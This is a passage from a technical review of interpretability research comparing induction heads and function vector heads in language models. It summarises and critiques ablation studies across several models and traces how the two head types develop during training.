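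This result was not inevitable, even though a head's output is always a weighted sum. A head's attention weights compete with one another and depend on the whole prompt, so removing the other examples could have changed them in ways that no fixed set of weights could capture. However, when Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment that reconstructed each vector using examples from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80–0.85. Much of the good fit therefore comes from examples of the same task producing similar vectors, and the rest depends on the particular examples in the prompt.

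The researchers then made some examples ambiguous. In a past-tense task, "make: made" is clear, but "let: let" could equally be an example of copying. These are the weights in Gemma 2 2B for prompts with five examples:

| Example | Ordinary past-tense prompts | Prompts where only the 2nd and 4th are clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 2nd | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 3rd | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 4th | 0.28 | 0.50 |
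| 5th | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The second example has the largest weight even in ordinary prompts, so its position explains part of its weight in the other column. The last three rows are more informative, because the fourth example's weight rises from 0.28 to 0.50 while the weights of its ambiguous neighbours fall close to zero.

In past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of them clear, 61% of the function vector (FV) heads' attention to examples went to the clear ones. When Wang and colleagues blocked attention between examples in earlier layers, the share was 32%, close to the 30% that an even split across the ten examples would give. The model seems to identify informative examples partly by comparing them, before the FV heads collect the results. On a task that converts simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, though, the heads attended more to clear examples even without this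 comparison.

Letting the examples attend to one another could improve the vector by changing where the final position attends or what content it retrieves from there. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by taking the attention pattern from one run and the content from another. Better-directed attention raised the vector's accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt design, and better content did so in 56. All these results concern simple tasks with short answers, and heads that the researchers had already selected by FV score.

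### What a high score shows

A high FV score shows that a head's average output on a task can help restore the correct answer when the examples are useless, but not that the model fails without that head. If two heads write the same information about the task and either is enough, both score high, but removing just one does no harm. Conversely, if a model needs two heads together, restoring either alone may achieve little, so both score low even though removing either would make the model fail.

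Such interactions affect real measurements. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that the ranking of heads in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit depends on which version of the indirect effect the experimenter measures. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, one version also varied between prompts by more than its average size, so a head's average score may poorly describe its effect on individual prompts.

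Heads other than the highest-scoring ones can also supply a working vector. Adler and colleagues also selected heads by how far their average output on a task differed from the prediction based on ordinary text. In Gemma 2 2B, this method and the FV score had only two or three heads out of ten in common. Vectors summed from the alternative heads did better on past tenses (96% accuracy against 47%) but failed on capitals (1% against 91%). In GPT-J, the two methods had more heads in common and worked about equally well.

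The averaging step also favours heads that write similar outputs on every prompt of a task. An induction head that promotes "Athens" on one prompt and "Lima" on another may be useful each time, but its average output is a blend of many capitals and would do little to restore "Cairo". A low FV score is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant. The score also doesn't show whether a head's output generalises across prompt formats, which *Causality ≠ Invariance* examines, and it can miss heads that work against the correct answer, like those in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. Researchers have to remove FV heads to find out whether a model depends on them, as Yin and Steinhardt did in twelve models.

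## Ablations that credited induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads only from small models and measured the effect on loss. Later researchers removed them from much larger models and measured few-shot accuracy directly. Their results are the strongest evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot learning.

### Pruning a 66-billion-parameter model

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked how many of its heads a large model needs for few-shot tasks. They studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 4,608 heads, on 14 datasets covering science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. The prompts contained zero, one or five examples.

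Removing each head in turn and rerunning every task would have taken too long, so they estimated importance from gradients:

importance of head h = average over prompts of | aₕ · ∂L/∂aₕ |

Here aₕ is the head's output and L is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero, and a single forward and backward pass computes it for all heads. Because of the absolute value, a head that makes the correct answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

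The researchers then zeroed heads in batches of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until they had zeroed about 70% of the heads.

The researchers measured induction scores on random sequences repeated four times to test whether the important heads were induction heads. A small set of heads scored highly, mostly in the upper half of the model. The important heads clustered in the middle layers and only partly overlapped with this set. The researchers also removed heads, starting with the least important, and added up the induction scores of those that remained. The total fell slowly at first and steeply only after 40% of the heads had been removed, so the least important heads contributed little to induction.

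This evidence is suggestive but weaker than an ablation of induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt cite the work as showing that removing induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues never removed those heads as a group. Their curves suggest that the model can do without some of its induction ability, since the total score fell steeply between 40% and 70% while accuracy held up.

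The importance ranking also wasn't specific to learning from examples. The average correlation between the rankings for zero and five examples was 0.37, nearly as high as the 0.41 between those for one and five. Many of the important heads were probably useful for the tasks in general. But heads that mattered with examples tended to have higher induction scores than heads that mattered without them.

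### Removing the induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama. Only about 3% of Llama's heads scored 0.3 or more, so the 3% ablation removed nearly all of its clear induction heads.

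They replaced each head's output with its average over ordinary English sentences, which contain no information about the tasks. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Their first tasks used invented patterns with meaningless labels. This short prompt follows the format of the "repetition" task:

> T R W C: Bar, G D G D: Foo, L Z L Z: Foo, K A N U: Bar, J E J E:

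The right answer is "Foo", because the letters alternate. In the "recursion" task, the last three letters are the same, as in "V H H H", and in "centre-embedding", the letters mirror each other, as in "C B V B C". Other tasks used word pairs, labelled "Foo" for a fruit and an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. These resemble the word-pair prompt that Olsson and colleagues used, but here the researchers tested the effect of removing the heads.

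These are Llama's accuracies in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt, or 20 for the task with four labels:

| Task | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
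| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Chance is 50% with two labels and 25% with four. Removing 1% of the heads caused a drop of 31.6 percentage points on repetition, which is the paper's headline figure of "up to ~32%". Removing 3% brought all three letter tasks to within three points of chance.

Ablation reduced performance less on the two-label word task, perhaps because that task is easier. The first word alone determines the label, since fruits always go with "Foo". With four labels, a fruit can precede either an animal or a profession, so the model has to use both words.

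InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern with smaller drops. Removing 1% of its heads lowered its scores by at most 18.2 points, and it still got 72.5% on repetition with 3% removed.

Crosbie and Shutova also tried zero ablation. The results for induction heads were similar, but removing a random 3% of heads now lowered Llama's repetition score by only 0.1 points, compared with 11.6 before. They drew these random heads from any layer except the last, so the smaller drop could come from the different layers or from replacing the heads' outputs with zeros. The earlier, layer-matched control is fairer, and removing induction heads still hurt performance far more than removing those random heads.

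### Language tasks

The researchers then tested ordinary classification datasets. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On a task of spotting subjective sentences, Llama scored 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with them, a benefit of 22.1 points. With 1% of heads removed, the scores were 52.7% and 60.7%, so the benefit fell to 8.0 points.

The paper reports such changes as percentages of the original benefit, which can mislead. Sentiment classification lost 113% of its benefit, but that benefit was only 2.2 points to begin with. The table gives the benefit in points, calculated from the reported accuracies:

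| Task | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective sentences | 22.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Word senses | 10.2 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Hate speech | 10.2 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 8.3 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Sentiment | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Yes/no questions | 1.8 | 1.5 | −5.8 | 5.1 |

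According to the abstract, removing induction heads brought few-shot performance close to the level without examples. The 3% ablation did this on the last three tasks, but on the other three, examples still improved accuracy by at least five points. On hate speech the improvement grew, because accuracy without examples fell while accuracy with them hardly changed.

The evidence is clearer when the labels are meaningless. With the sentiment labels "Positive" and "Negative", removing induction heads amounting to 1% of Llama's heads lowered ten-shot accuracy by 2.1 points. With the labels "Foo" and "Bar", removing them lowered accuracy from 94.0% to about 71%, while removing random heads lowered it by one point. The model can judge sentiment without examples, but it needs them to learn whether "Foo" or "Bar" means "positive". Induction heads seem to matter most for learning what the labels mean.

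### Attention knockout

Removing a head removes all of its functions, including those unrelated to induction. Crosbie and Shutova therefore also used attention knockout, which stops a head from attending to chosen positions but otherwise leaves it working.

A head gives each earlier position a match score, s, and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one. Knockout adds a term m to each score before this conversion:

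a(c → r) = exp(s(c, r) + m(c, r)) / Σₖ exp(s(c, k) + m(c, k))

Here a(c → r) is the weight that the current position c gives to position r, and k runs over all positions that c can attend to. Nothing changes if m is zero, but if m is minus infinity, the weight on that position becomes exactly zero and the other weights increase so that they still sum to one.

The researchers blocked each token from attending to any token that came directly after an earlier token of its own category. Suppose a prompt contains "cherry rabbit: Foo" and ends with "fig cat:". At "fig", an ablated head can't attend to "rabbit", because "rabbit" followed a fruit. At the last colon, it can't attend to "Foo" or any other label, because labels follow colons. The head can still attend to other tokens and add its output to the residual stream.

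If blocking the induction pattern does as much damage as removing the whole head, the head was probably contributing through that pattern. This was largely the case in Llama. Blocking the pattern in 3% of heads lowered the score on repetition by 32.6 points, compared with 39.8 for removing the heads. On the two-label word task above, the drops were 17.2 and 30.0 points, respectively, so the heads apparently contributed in other ways there too.

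In the repetition task, removing an induction head could hide the pattern in the query without affecting the model's ability to learn from the examples. In "J E J E", for instance, an induction head at the second "J" would attend to the first "E", which may be how the model notices that the letters repeat. The knockout helps here because, in the letter tasks, it blocked only the pattern involving labels, line breaks and colons, so the query's letters could still attend to one another. Accuracy still fell most of the way, so the main loss must have come from how the heads read the examples.

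In InternLM, blocking the pattern did more harm than removing the heads. With 3% of heads affected, accuracy on repetition was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on this pattern to work. Another possible explanation is that a blocked head shifts its attention to other tokens and may add misleading information, whereas a removed head adds only a constant.

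The researchers used knockout only on the pattern tasks, and they didn't report blocking the same positions in random heads. The method also can't separate induction heads from FV heads. Todd and colleagues found that FV heads at the final position attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The knockout blocks exactly those positions, so it would disable both functions in a head that performed both.

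### Repetition patterns and item order

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) used similar pattern tasks with Llama-3.1-8B but scored the two labels separately. With ten examples, removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered the correctly labelled share of patterned sequences by 53 to 77 percentage points and raised that of sequences without a pattern by 3 to 38 points. The ablated model answered "no pattern" more often, which overall accuracy alone would not show. Since half the sequences had a pattern, the net loss of accuracy was about 19 to 31 points.

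Doan and colleagues also removed 250 "repetition neurons", units in the perceptrons of the last layers that become more active when the model repeats itself. Removing these and the induction heads together lowered accuracy on patterned sequences by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. They suggest that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate these neurons. However, some of the ablated model's outputs were broken, so part of the drop may have come from more general damage to the model.

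Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran the item-order experiment in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. Their prompts contained 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and ended with a new list for the model to copy. They measured the probability that the model followed one letter with the next letter in the list. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, this probability was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 when they removed 50 induction heads and to 0.90 when they removed 50 random heads.

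The results were noisy, and removing 100 random heads also ruined performance. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues limit their claim to recalling items in order and point to function vectors as a complementary mechanism for more abstract tasks.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for SpiritLM, a model of speech and text. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores substantially reduced in-context learning, while removing random heads had only a small effect.

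### Which tasks copying could solve

The item-order task is pure copying. In the pattern tasks, the answer is always a label that already appears in the prompt, so they resemble extractive tasks. Literal induction can't solve them because both labels have followed colons, but a head that matches more loosely could. Crosbie and Shutova designed the two-label word tasks to require this looser matching. For the query "mango shark", for instance, they left out examples such as "mango monkey".

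The model can also copy "Yes" or "No" from the examples in most of their language tasks, although it can often answer those without examples. Bansal and colleagues used more varied datasets, and many of the science and commonsense questions require knowledge that the examples don't contain.

None of these researchers removed induction heads on a task like naming capitals, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Doan and colleagues tested translation into English, but they removed only neurons on that task. The results therefore show that induction heads matter when a model has to learn which label goes with which kind of input, but not that they matter when the model has to supply the answer itself.

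None of these experiments controlled for heads that score high as both induction heads and function vector (FV) heads. Bansal and colleagues published before function vectors were discovered, and the later studies didn't measure FV scores. The two types of head overlap in some models, so removing the top induction heads may also remove some FV heads. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out other mechanisms. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for the overlap by keeping the top FV heads when they removed induction heads.

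## The twelve-model comparison of 2025

The earlier ablation studies removed one type of head and used one measure of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt of UC Berkeley scored every head in twelve models for both induction and function vectors. They removed each type in turn and measured the effect on few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference. They posted the work in February 2025, and the final version, for the ICML machine learning conference that July, has the same main findings.

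### Models and tasks

The twelve models are seven from the Pythia suite, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Unlike Olsson and colleagues' large models, all have public weights, so outside researchers could run the experiment.

| Model | Parameters | Heads | Heads in the top 2% | Accuracy with no heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 70 million | 48 | 1 | 10–15% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 144 | 3 | 30–40% |
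| Pythia 160M | 160 million | 144 | 3 | 25–30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 384 | 8 | 30–40% |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | 384 | 8 | 40–50% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 720 | 14 | 30–40% |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | 128 | 3 | 50–60% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 384 | 8 | 50–60% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 1,200 | 24 | 40–50% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 1,024 | 20 | 50–60% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 1,024 | 20 | 50–60% |
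| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 1,024 | 20 | 60–70% |

The accuracies are approximate because the paper gives them only in charts. The number of heads doesn't rise steadily with model size. Pythia 1B has fewer heads than GPT-2, but each is four times as wide.

The researchers used 45 tasks, 37 of them from Todd and colleagues. They computed FV scores on 26 of those 37 and kept the other 11 for testing. Choosing the FV heads on the test tasks would have given those heads an unfair advantage.

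They also added eight test tasks. Four are variations on the existing ones, such as translating from French to English or capitalising a word's second letter. The other four are "binding" tasks, in which the model must track which attribute belongs to which item.

That makes 19 test tasks, each with 100 prompts of ten examples. An average over 1,900 prompts has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so random variation in the choice of prompts can't explain the large drops described below.

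### How much the two types overlap

In each model, Yin and Steinhardt counted the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads and the 2% with the highest FV scores as FV heads. The two sets shared no heads in seven of the twelve models and 5–15% of their heads in the other five.

In the models with few heads, zero overlap is weak evidence about whether the two scores are related. Pythia 70M has one head in each set, and GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B have three. A single shared head would have meant an overlap of at least 33%, so these four models must be among the seven with none. The two scores therefore pick out different heads in these models, but two random sets of three heads from a model with 144 would also share no head about 94% of the time.

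The larger models are more informative. An overlap of 5–15% between sets of 20 heads means one to three shared heads, which is small but more than the average of 0.4 that random sets would share.

The researchers also checked where each type of head ranks on the other's score. In most models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly on FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place. A high rank doesn't necessarily mean a high score, because most heads score close to zero on both measures.

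The paper also describes FV heads as sitting slightly deeper than induction heads. They do on average in most of the models, but the difference is often small compared with the spread. Of the eleven models with enough heads for a statistical test, only three had a p-value of about 0.05 or less. In GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B, the induction heads were very slightly deeper.

### Ablation with exclusion

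Because the two scores are related, removing the top induction heads also removes some FV heads. The researchers controlled for this with ablation with exclusion. To remove n induction heads, they took

the n heads with the highest induction scores, among those outside the top 2% for FV score

and they did the reverse to remove n FV heads.

Here is how this works in a model with 1,024 heads. The top 2% for each score is 20 heads, and the experimenter wants to remove 5% of the model, or 51 heads. Suppose that two heads are in the top 20 on both scores, and that four more of the top 20 FV heads rank between 21st and 51st for induction. (These two numbers are invented.) Ordinary ablation would remove all six of these FV heads. Ablation with exclusion skips them and removes the next six heads in the induction ranking instead:

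| | Ordinary induction ablation | Induction ablation with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 51 | 51 |
| Lowest induction rank removed | 51st | 57th |
| Top 20 induction heads removed | 20 | 18 |
| Top 20 FV heads removed | 6 | 0 |

The two ablations remove the same number of heads, so exclusion changes only which heads they remove. It makes a bigger difference in larger ablations. At 20%, the largest ablation in the study, ordinary ablation removes the top 205 heads for induction. These probably include most of the top 20 FV heads, which typically rank between 50th and 100th for induction, while ablation with exclusion leaves all 20 in place.

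### Effects on few-shot accuracy

The researchers mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads. They compared the results with those from the intact model and from removing random heads.

Without exclusion, removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. As the researchers removed more heads, the damage from the two types became more similar.

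With exclusion, most of the damage from removing induction heads disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Pythia 6.9B got a little over half of the answers right when intact, and only around 20% after losing FV heads. Some of those correct answers may be guesses, because several tasks have only a few possible answers.

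Yin and Steinhardt concluded that ordinary induction ablation did damage mostly because some of the ablated heads were also FV heads. As long as a model kept its top 2% of FV heads, it could do the tasks with reasonable accuracy.

In Llama 2 7B, the most damaging ablation without exclusion reduced accuracy to about 20%. With exclusion, accuracy never fell below 30%, even though the researchers removed just as many heads. The difference must come from the heads that exclusion protects from ablation, which rank in the top 2% on one score and fairly high on the other.

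Pythia 70M, the smallest model, is an exception to the main finding. The researchers write in the paper's introduction that removing FV heads does more damage in all twelve models, but they later acknowledge that the two types have similar effects in this one. Overlap between the two types may explain this. When the researchers removed 20% of the model's heads, about ten in all, the induction and FV lists shared at least 70% of their heads. Exclusion protects only one head from each ablation, so the two ablations must still have removed mostly the same heads.

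The gap also grows with model size partly because the smaller models can't do most of these tasks even when intact, so they have little accuracy to lose. Pythia 70M answers no more than 15% of the prompts correctly, so no ablation can lower its accuracy by more than 15 points. Intact Pythia 70M and GPT-2 translated none of the English-to-German prompts correctly, and Pythia 160M translated about 1% correctly.

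This problem doesn't affect the comparison within a single large model. Pythia 6.9B's accuracy had plenty of room to fall, and removing FV heads lowered it much more than removing induction heads did.

### Effects on the token-loss difference

The researchers then repeated the ablations with exclusion and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the pattern reversed, and removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads.

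Ablating the induction heads barely affected few-shot accuracy, but it did affect how much the models gained from a longer context. The second result is evidence that the ablation worked. If neither measure had changed, the researchers might have picked the wrong heads, or other heads might have taken over their function. Because the ablation did have an effect, the small change in accuracy indicates that few-shot accuracy depended little on these heads.

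However, the gap in token-loss difference narrowed with model size, while the gap in accuracy widened. This check is therefore weakest in the largest models, where the claim about accuracy is strongest.

The token-loss difference is also hard to interpret in a badly damaged model. In Llama 2 7B, at least one of the ablations brought it to around −2, meaning the model predicted the 500th token far worse than the 50th. A model that only failed to use the extra context would score about zero, so the ablation must have caused some wider failure that worsened as the text got longer.

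Kapl and colleagues later used both measures on models with up to three billion parameters. They made the token-loss difference a little more robust by averaging the loss over positions 40–60 and 490–510. This smooths out spikes at single positions, but it wouldn't prevent a failure like the one in Llama 2.

### Changing the substitute

The researchers also tried zero ablation and "random ablation" in place of mean ablation on Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B. Random ablation replaces a head's output with the output of a different, randomly chosen head. It is a harsh test because later layers receive a vector that the original head would probably never produce.

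Both methods led to the same conclusions, with and without exclusion, but did more damage overall than mean ablation. The lowest accuracy for Pythia 6.9B was about 10%, compared with about 20% under mean ablation. The extra damage is consistent with Li and Janson's finding in GPT-2 small that part of the damage comes from confusing the model rather than from removing information. This confusion affects both types of head, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

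### Head scores and model size

Yin and Steinhardt found no trend toward higher FV scores in larger models, though such a trend might be expected if FV heads matter more there. The highest FV scores were about 0.12 in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, about 0.015 in Llama 2 7B, and about 0.005 in Pythia 70M.

Induction scores hardly changed with model size. The best heads scored just under 0.5 in most models, which is probably close to the maximum. The researchers divided each head's score by its total attention, and half of that total comes from the first copy of the random sequence, where there is nothing to match yet.

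The researchers suggest that FV scores depend on a head's width relative to the model's size. Heads in Pythia 1B output 256 numbers and those in Pythia 1.4B output 128, compared with 64 to 80 in the other models of similar size. A wider head can carry more information, so restoring one might do more to recover the answer. This explanation is tentative because it rests mainly on two models.

The low scores in Llama 2 may also mean that the model spreads task information over many heads, so no single head can restore much. The choice of tasks may matter too, since Todd and colleagues got a score about three times as high for the best head in the same model. FV scores are therefore better for ranking the heads within a model than for comparing models.

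The researchers also tested whether the top 2% of FV heads could supply a working function vector. They built vectors for 40 tasks as Todd and colleagues did and added them to prompts with shuffled labels. In most models, this recovered most of the accuracy achieved with correct examples. It failed in Pythia 2.8B, even though removing the FV heads from that model lowered its accuracy. Perhaps these heads carry information that varies from prompt to prompt, which averaging would lose, or the vector may work only in combination with other heads that the shuffled labels disrupt.

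### The three explanations for the earlier findings

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work credited induction heads with in-context learning. It used a different measure, it did not account for the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads, and some of it focused on small models. They consider the different measure the most important reason.

The difference in measure is a good explanation for the 2022 result. Olsson and colleagues based their hypothesis on the token-loss difference, and induction heads do matter more on that measure in most of the twelve models. The two findings are compatible unless the older one is read as a claim about few-shot accuracy. But the difference in measure can't explain the later ablation studies, because Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did, and still found large drops after ablating induction heads.

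The overlap could account for those drops. Yin and Steinhardt reproduced the effect in their own models, and most of it disappeared when they spared the top FV heads. They did not try this on Llama-3-8B or on the letter tasks, where the size of the drops leaves some doubt. Removing 1% of Llama's heads, or about ten, lowered accuracy on the repetition task by 31.6 points. If the overlap in that model is also 5–15%, one or two of the ten were FV heads, and that is a big drop to attribute to so few. Repeating the experiment with the top FV heads spared would show whether the overlap explains it.

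Model size explains the least. It may partly explain why Olsson and colleagues got strong results in models with a few layers. They had suggested that other kinds of heads might contribute more than induction heads in large models, and the twelve-model comparison fits that suggestion. But Crosbie and Shutova used models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, both larger than any of the twelve. If induction heads mattered less in larger models, removing them should have had little effect in those two.

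A difference in tasks may matter as much as any of these. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the answer was always in the prompt, but Yin and Steinhardt class 16 of their 19 test tasks as abstractive. Only three are extractive: naming the organisation in a sentence, picking the animal from a short list, and choosing the first of five items. An average over these 19 tasks gives little weight to the problems that induction heads are best suited to.

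The split isn't exact, because copying labels can help with some of the 16 tasks, such as sorting news stories into topics. Both ablation studies could still be right about their own tasks if induction heads matter much less when the model has to produce its own answer.

### What exclusion leaves open

With exclusion, neither ablation touches the heads that rank in the top 2% on both scores. A large model has at most a few such heads, but they may be important. If sparing them preserves accuracy, the reason could be their FV function, their induction function, or the combination. Finding out would require disabling one function while leaving the other intact, as Crosbie and Shutova tried to do with attention knockout. The results with exclusion therefore support the claim that few-shot accuracy depends little on induction heads that are not also among the strongest FV heads, but not the broader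 claim that induction heads don't matter.

The 2% cut-off is also arbitrary. In a model with 1,024 heads, the head ranked 21st by FV score is not protected and can be ablated as an induction head. The weak effect of induction ablation is therefore more convincing, since the model stayed reasonably accurate even though it also lost some moderately strong FV heads.

The FV ablation has the opposite problem. It spares the top 20 induction heads but can remove the 21st, so some of the damage might come from lost induction. That share is probably small, because removing much stronger induction heads did little harm.

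The random control has a flaw that matters more as the ablations get larger. The paper describes the control heads only as randomly sampled, and a random 20% of a 1,024-head model would include about four of the top 20 FV heads, whereas induction ablation with exclusion includes none. If the top FV heads are as important as the results suggest, ablating those four should do some damage. Induction heads could then be somewhat more important than average heads and still only match the control. The comparison is fairer at 5%, where a random sample would include about one of the top 20.

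Random heads can also come from any layer, while the induction and FV heads are concentrated in certain layers. Crosbie and Shutova matched the layers in their main control. Yin and Steinhardt included a variant that drew random heads from one chosen layer, but a layer in the largest models has only 32 heads, so to remove 51 they had to take at least 19 from other layers.

The small drops could also mean that FV heads compensated for the missing induction heads. One could check by removing the FV heads first and then measuring how much further accuracy falls when the induction heads are also removed. If this further drop is larger than the drop from removing induction heads alone, the FV heads had been compensating. The tasks would need to be easy enough that the model still had some accuracy after losing its FV heads.

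### How the two types were selected

The most serious objection is that the researchers chose FV heads using a score that depends on the probability of the correct answer in few-shot prompts, which is very close to what the experiment then measures. The score they used to choose induction heads depends only on where a head attends in random text.

Separating the tasks solves part of this problem, because it ensures that the FV heads weren't chosen just because they happened to help with the 19 test tasks. But many of the test tasks are closely related to some of the 26 scoring tasks. For example, the researchers scored heads on English-to-French and English-to-Spanish translation and tested them on English-to-German. They also scored heads on choosing the last item in a list and tested them on choosing the first. The prompts in both sets had the same format, with ten input-output pairs and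 a query. A head that helps models answer this kind of prompt in general would do well on both sets, even if it didn't represent the task.

The induction list may also include a few heads of a kind that Olsson and colleagues found in larger models, which attend to the right token but lower its probability. Ablating these heads might raise accuracy slightly and so hide some of the damage from ablating the useful ones. The FV ranking avoids this problem because a head that lowers the probability of the correct answer gets a negative score.

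The comparison isn't circular, however. Removing the heads with high FV scores might have done little harm, because other heads could have carried the same information.

The objection also mostly weakens one of the two main findings, the direct comparison in which FV heads matter more than induction heads, because the selection method favours FV heads. It has much less force against the finding that removing induction heads from the larger models does little more harm than removing random heads. That result doesn't depend on how the FV heads were chosen, apart from the few heads that exclusion protects from removal. The induction score is also the standard way to identify induction heads, and Crosbie and Shutova used the same kind of score when they argued that these heads are essential.

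A fairer comparison would select both types by their effects. An experimenter could rank induction heads by how much each one raises the probability of the repeated token in a random sequence. This would remove the heads that attend to the right token but don't copy it. The comparison would still favour FV heads somewhat, since random sequences are very different from few-shot prompts.

Yin and Steinhardt have released their data and the code for scoring heads, removing them with or without exclusion, and measuring both accuracy and the token-loss difference. They built part of it on code and tasks that Todd and colleagues had made public. The code also works with any of Pythia's public training checkpoints, which Yin and Steinhardt used to show that many FV heads begin as induction heads.

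## How the two head types develop during training

The twelve-model comparison used fully trained models. To see how the two types of head develop, Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of all seven Pythia models at eight training checkpoints each. Each model trains for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens.

| | Induction heads | FV heads |
|---|---|---|
| Appear at around step | 1,000 | 16,000 |
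| Tokens seen by then | 2 billion | 34 billion |
| Share of training completed | 0.7% | 11% |
| Average score afterwards | Levels off or dips slightly | Rises slowly until the end |

All seven models followed this pattern. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, then improved gradually for the rest of training. Yin and Steinhardt take the delay to mean that the FV mechanism is more complex and takes longer to learn.

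Some of the delay may come from how the heads are scored. Unlike the induction score, the FV score depends on whether the rest of the model can produce the correct answer. At step 1,000, a Pythia model may not have learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. A head could already encode that the task is to name capitals, but restoring its output wouldn't make "Cairo" more likely, so its FV score would be close to zero. Tasks that an early checkpoint can already do, such as picking the first item in a list, would better show when FV heads first appear.

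### What determines when induction heads form

The date when induction heads form is more certain. Xu measured how much more attention each head in Pythia 1B gives to the induction position than to other positions. At step 512, the head that would end up strongest gave the induction position only 3.9 times as much attention. By step 1,000, the strongest head in the model gave it 125 times as much.

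The formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives a similar answer. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so induction heads should begin to form after about 820 million tokens, or 390 steps. Some agreement is expected because Pythia models were among those they studied. Measured in updates rather than tokens, induction heads form earlier with larger batches. With 1,024-token sequences, they need about 2,800 updates at a batch size of 16 and about 780 at a batch size of 512.

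Whether the heads form at all depends on how repetitive the text is. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and varied two quantities. Frequency, f, is the share of tokens that complete a pattern of the form A B … A. Reliability, r, is how often B then follows again. Across 60 combinations, the boundary for forming induction heads was roughly

r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378)

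If a tenth of tokens complete the pattern, B has to follow about 37% of the time, but 20% is enough if half of them do. In natural text, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not reliably make them appear earlier.

Comparisons between architectures are less precise. Xu found at least three clear induction heads by 23 billion training tokens in OLMo 1B and by 20 billion in OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its perceptrons. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed much sooner.

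### Heads that change type

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads. Many of the future FV heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the heads that stayed induction heads. The future FV heads' induction scores then fell while their FV scores rose. The final induction heads had low FV scores throughout training.

That last finding must have at least one exception. In five of the twelve models, some heads are in the top 2% on both scores, with an overlap of 5–15%. Only four models outside the Pythia suite have enough heads for an overlap that small, so at least one Pythia model ends training with a head of both types.

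The one-way pattern is also less informative than it sounds. Hardly any head has a high FV score before step 16,000, long after the induction heads have formed, so heads had little chance to change from FV heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt also chose heads by their final scores, so their list of induction heads leaves out any head that lost the induction pattern during training. Measuring how often induction heads become FV heads would require tracking all the strong induction heads from step 1,000 onward. Yin and Steinhardt write of "many" converted heads but don't give a count.

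Xu did screen every head at each checkpoint, though not for FV scores, and found that early induction heads can end up in other roles:

- In Pythia 1B, three of them became attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token. Removing these three soon after they formed lowered accuracy on an artificial induction task by 10.2 points. Removing them at the end of training did no harm.
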